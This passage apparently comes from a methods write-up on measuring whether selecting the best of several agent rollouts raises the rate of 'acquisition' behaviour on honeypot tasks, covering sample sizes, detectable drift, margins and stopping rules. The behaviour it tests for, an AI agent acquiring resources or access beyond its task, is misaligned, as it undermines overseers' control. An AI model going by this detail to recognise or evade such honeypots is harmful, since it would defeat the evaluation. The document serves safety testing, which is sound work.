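Suppose 30% of rollouts pass, 5% contain acquisition and the within-task correlation is 0.3. Chance differences between rollouts then give each task's drift estimate a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the true drift also varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the total is √(7² + 10²), or 12.2. Dividing by √200 gives a standard error of 0.86 points, so the minimum detectable drift is about 2.4 points, which is a rise from 5% to 7.4%.

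Running independent best-of-8 selections and a separate unselected arm would take about 14,000 rollouts to detect the same rise. The plan needs 3,200 because it reuses every rollout and compares each task with itself. Its precision also depends on how the developer divides them:

| Tasks | Rollouts per task | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 16 | 2.4 points |
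| 100 | 32 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 64 | 4.2 points |

Using 400 tasks would make the estimate slightly more precise, but writing good honeypot tasks may cost more than running the agent. If two tasks from the same codebase have drifts that correlate at 0.3, the figure for 200 tasks rises to about 2.8 points. Replacing the test suite with a graded selector and raising N to 16 would increase it to a little over 4 points, because the estimate for each task would then depend on a single rollout.

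The developer also sets a margin of 2.5 points before starting. If the 95% interval lies above zero, the test has detected drift. If the upper limit of the 90% interval is below 2.5 points, any rise is negligible by the chosen standard. An agent with no drift has about a 90% chance of meeting that standard. A test can both detect drift and show that it is negligible when the drift is real but small.

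If neither happens, the result is inconclusive and the developer needs more tasks. Halving the minimum detectable drift would take 800 tasks instead of 200. The developer should set the conditions for adding tasks before seeing any results, because testing again after each new batch makes it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance.
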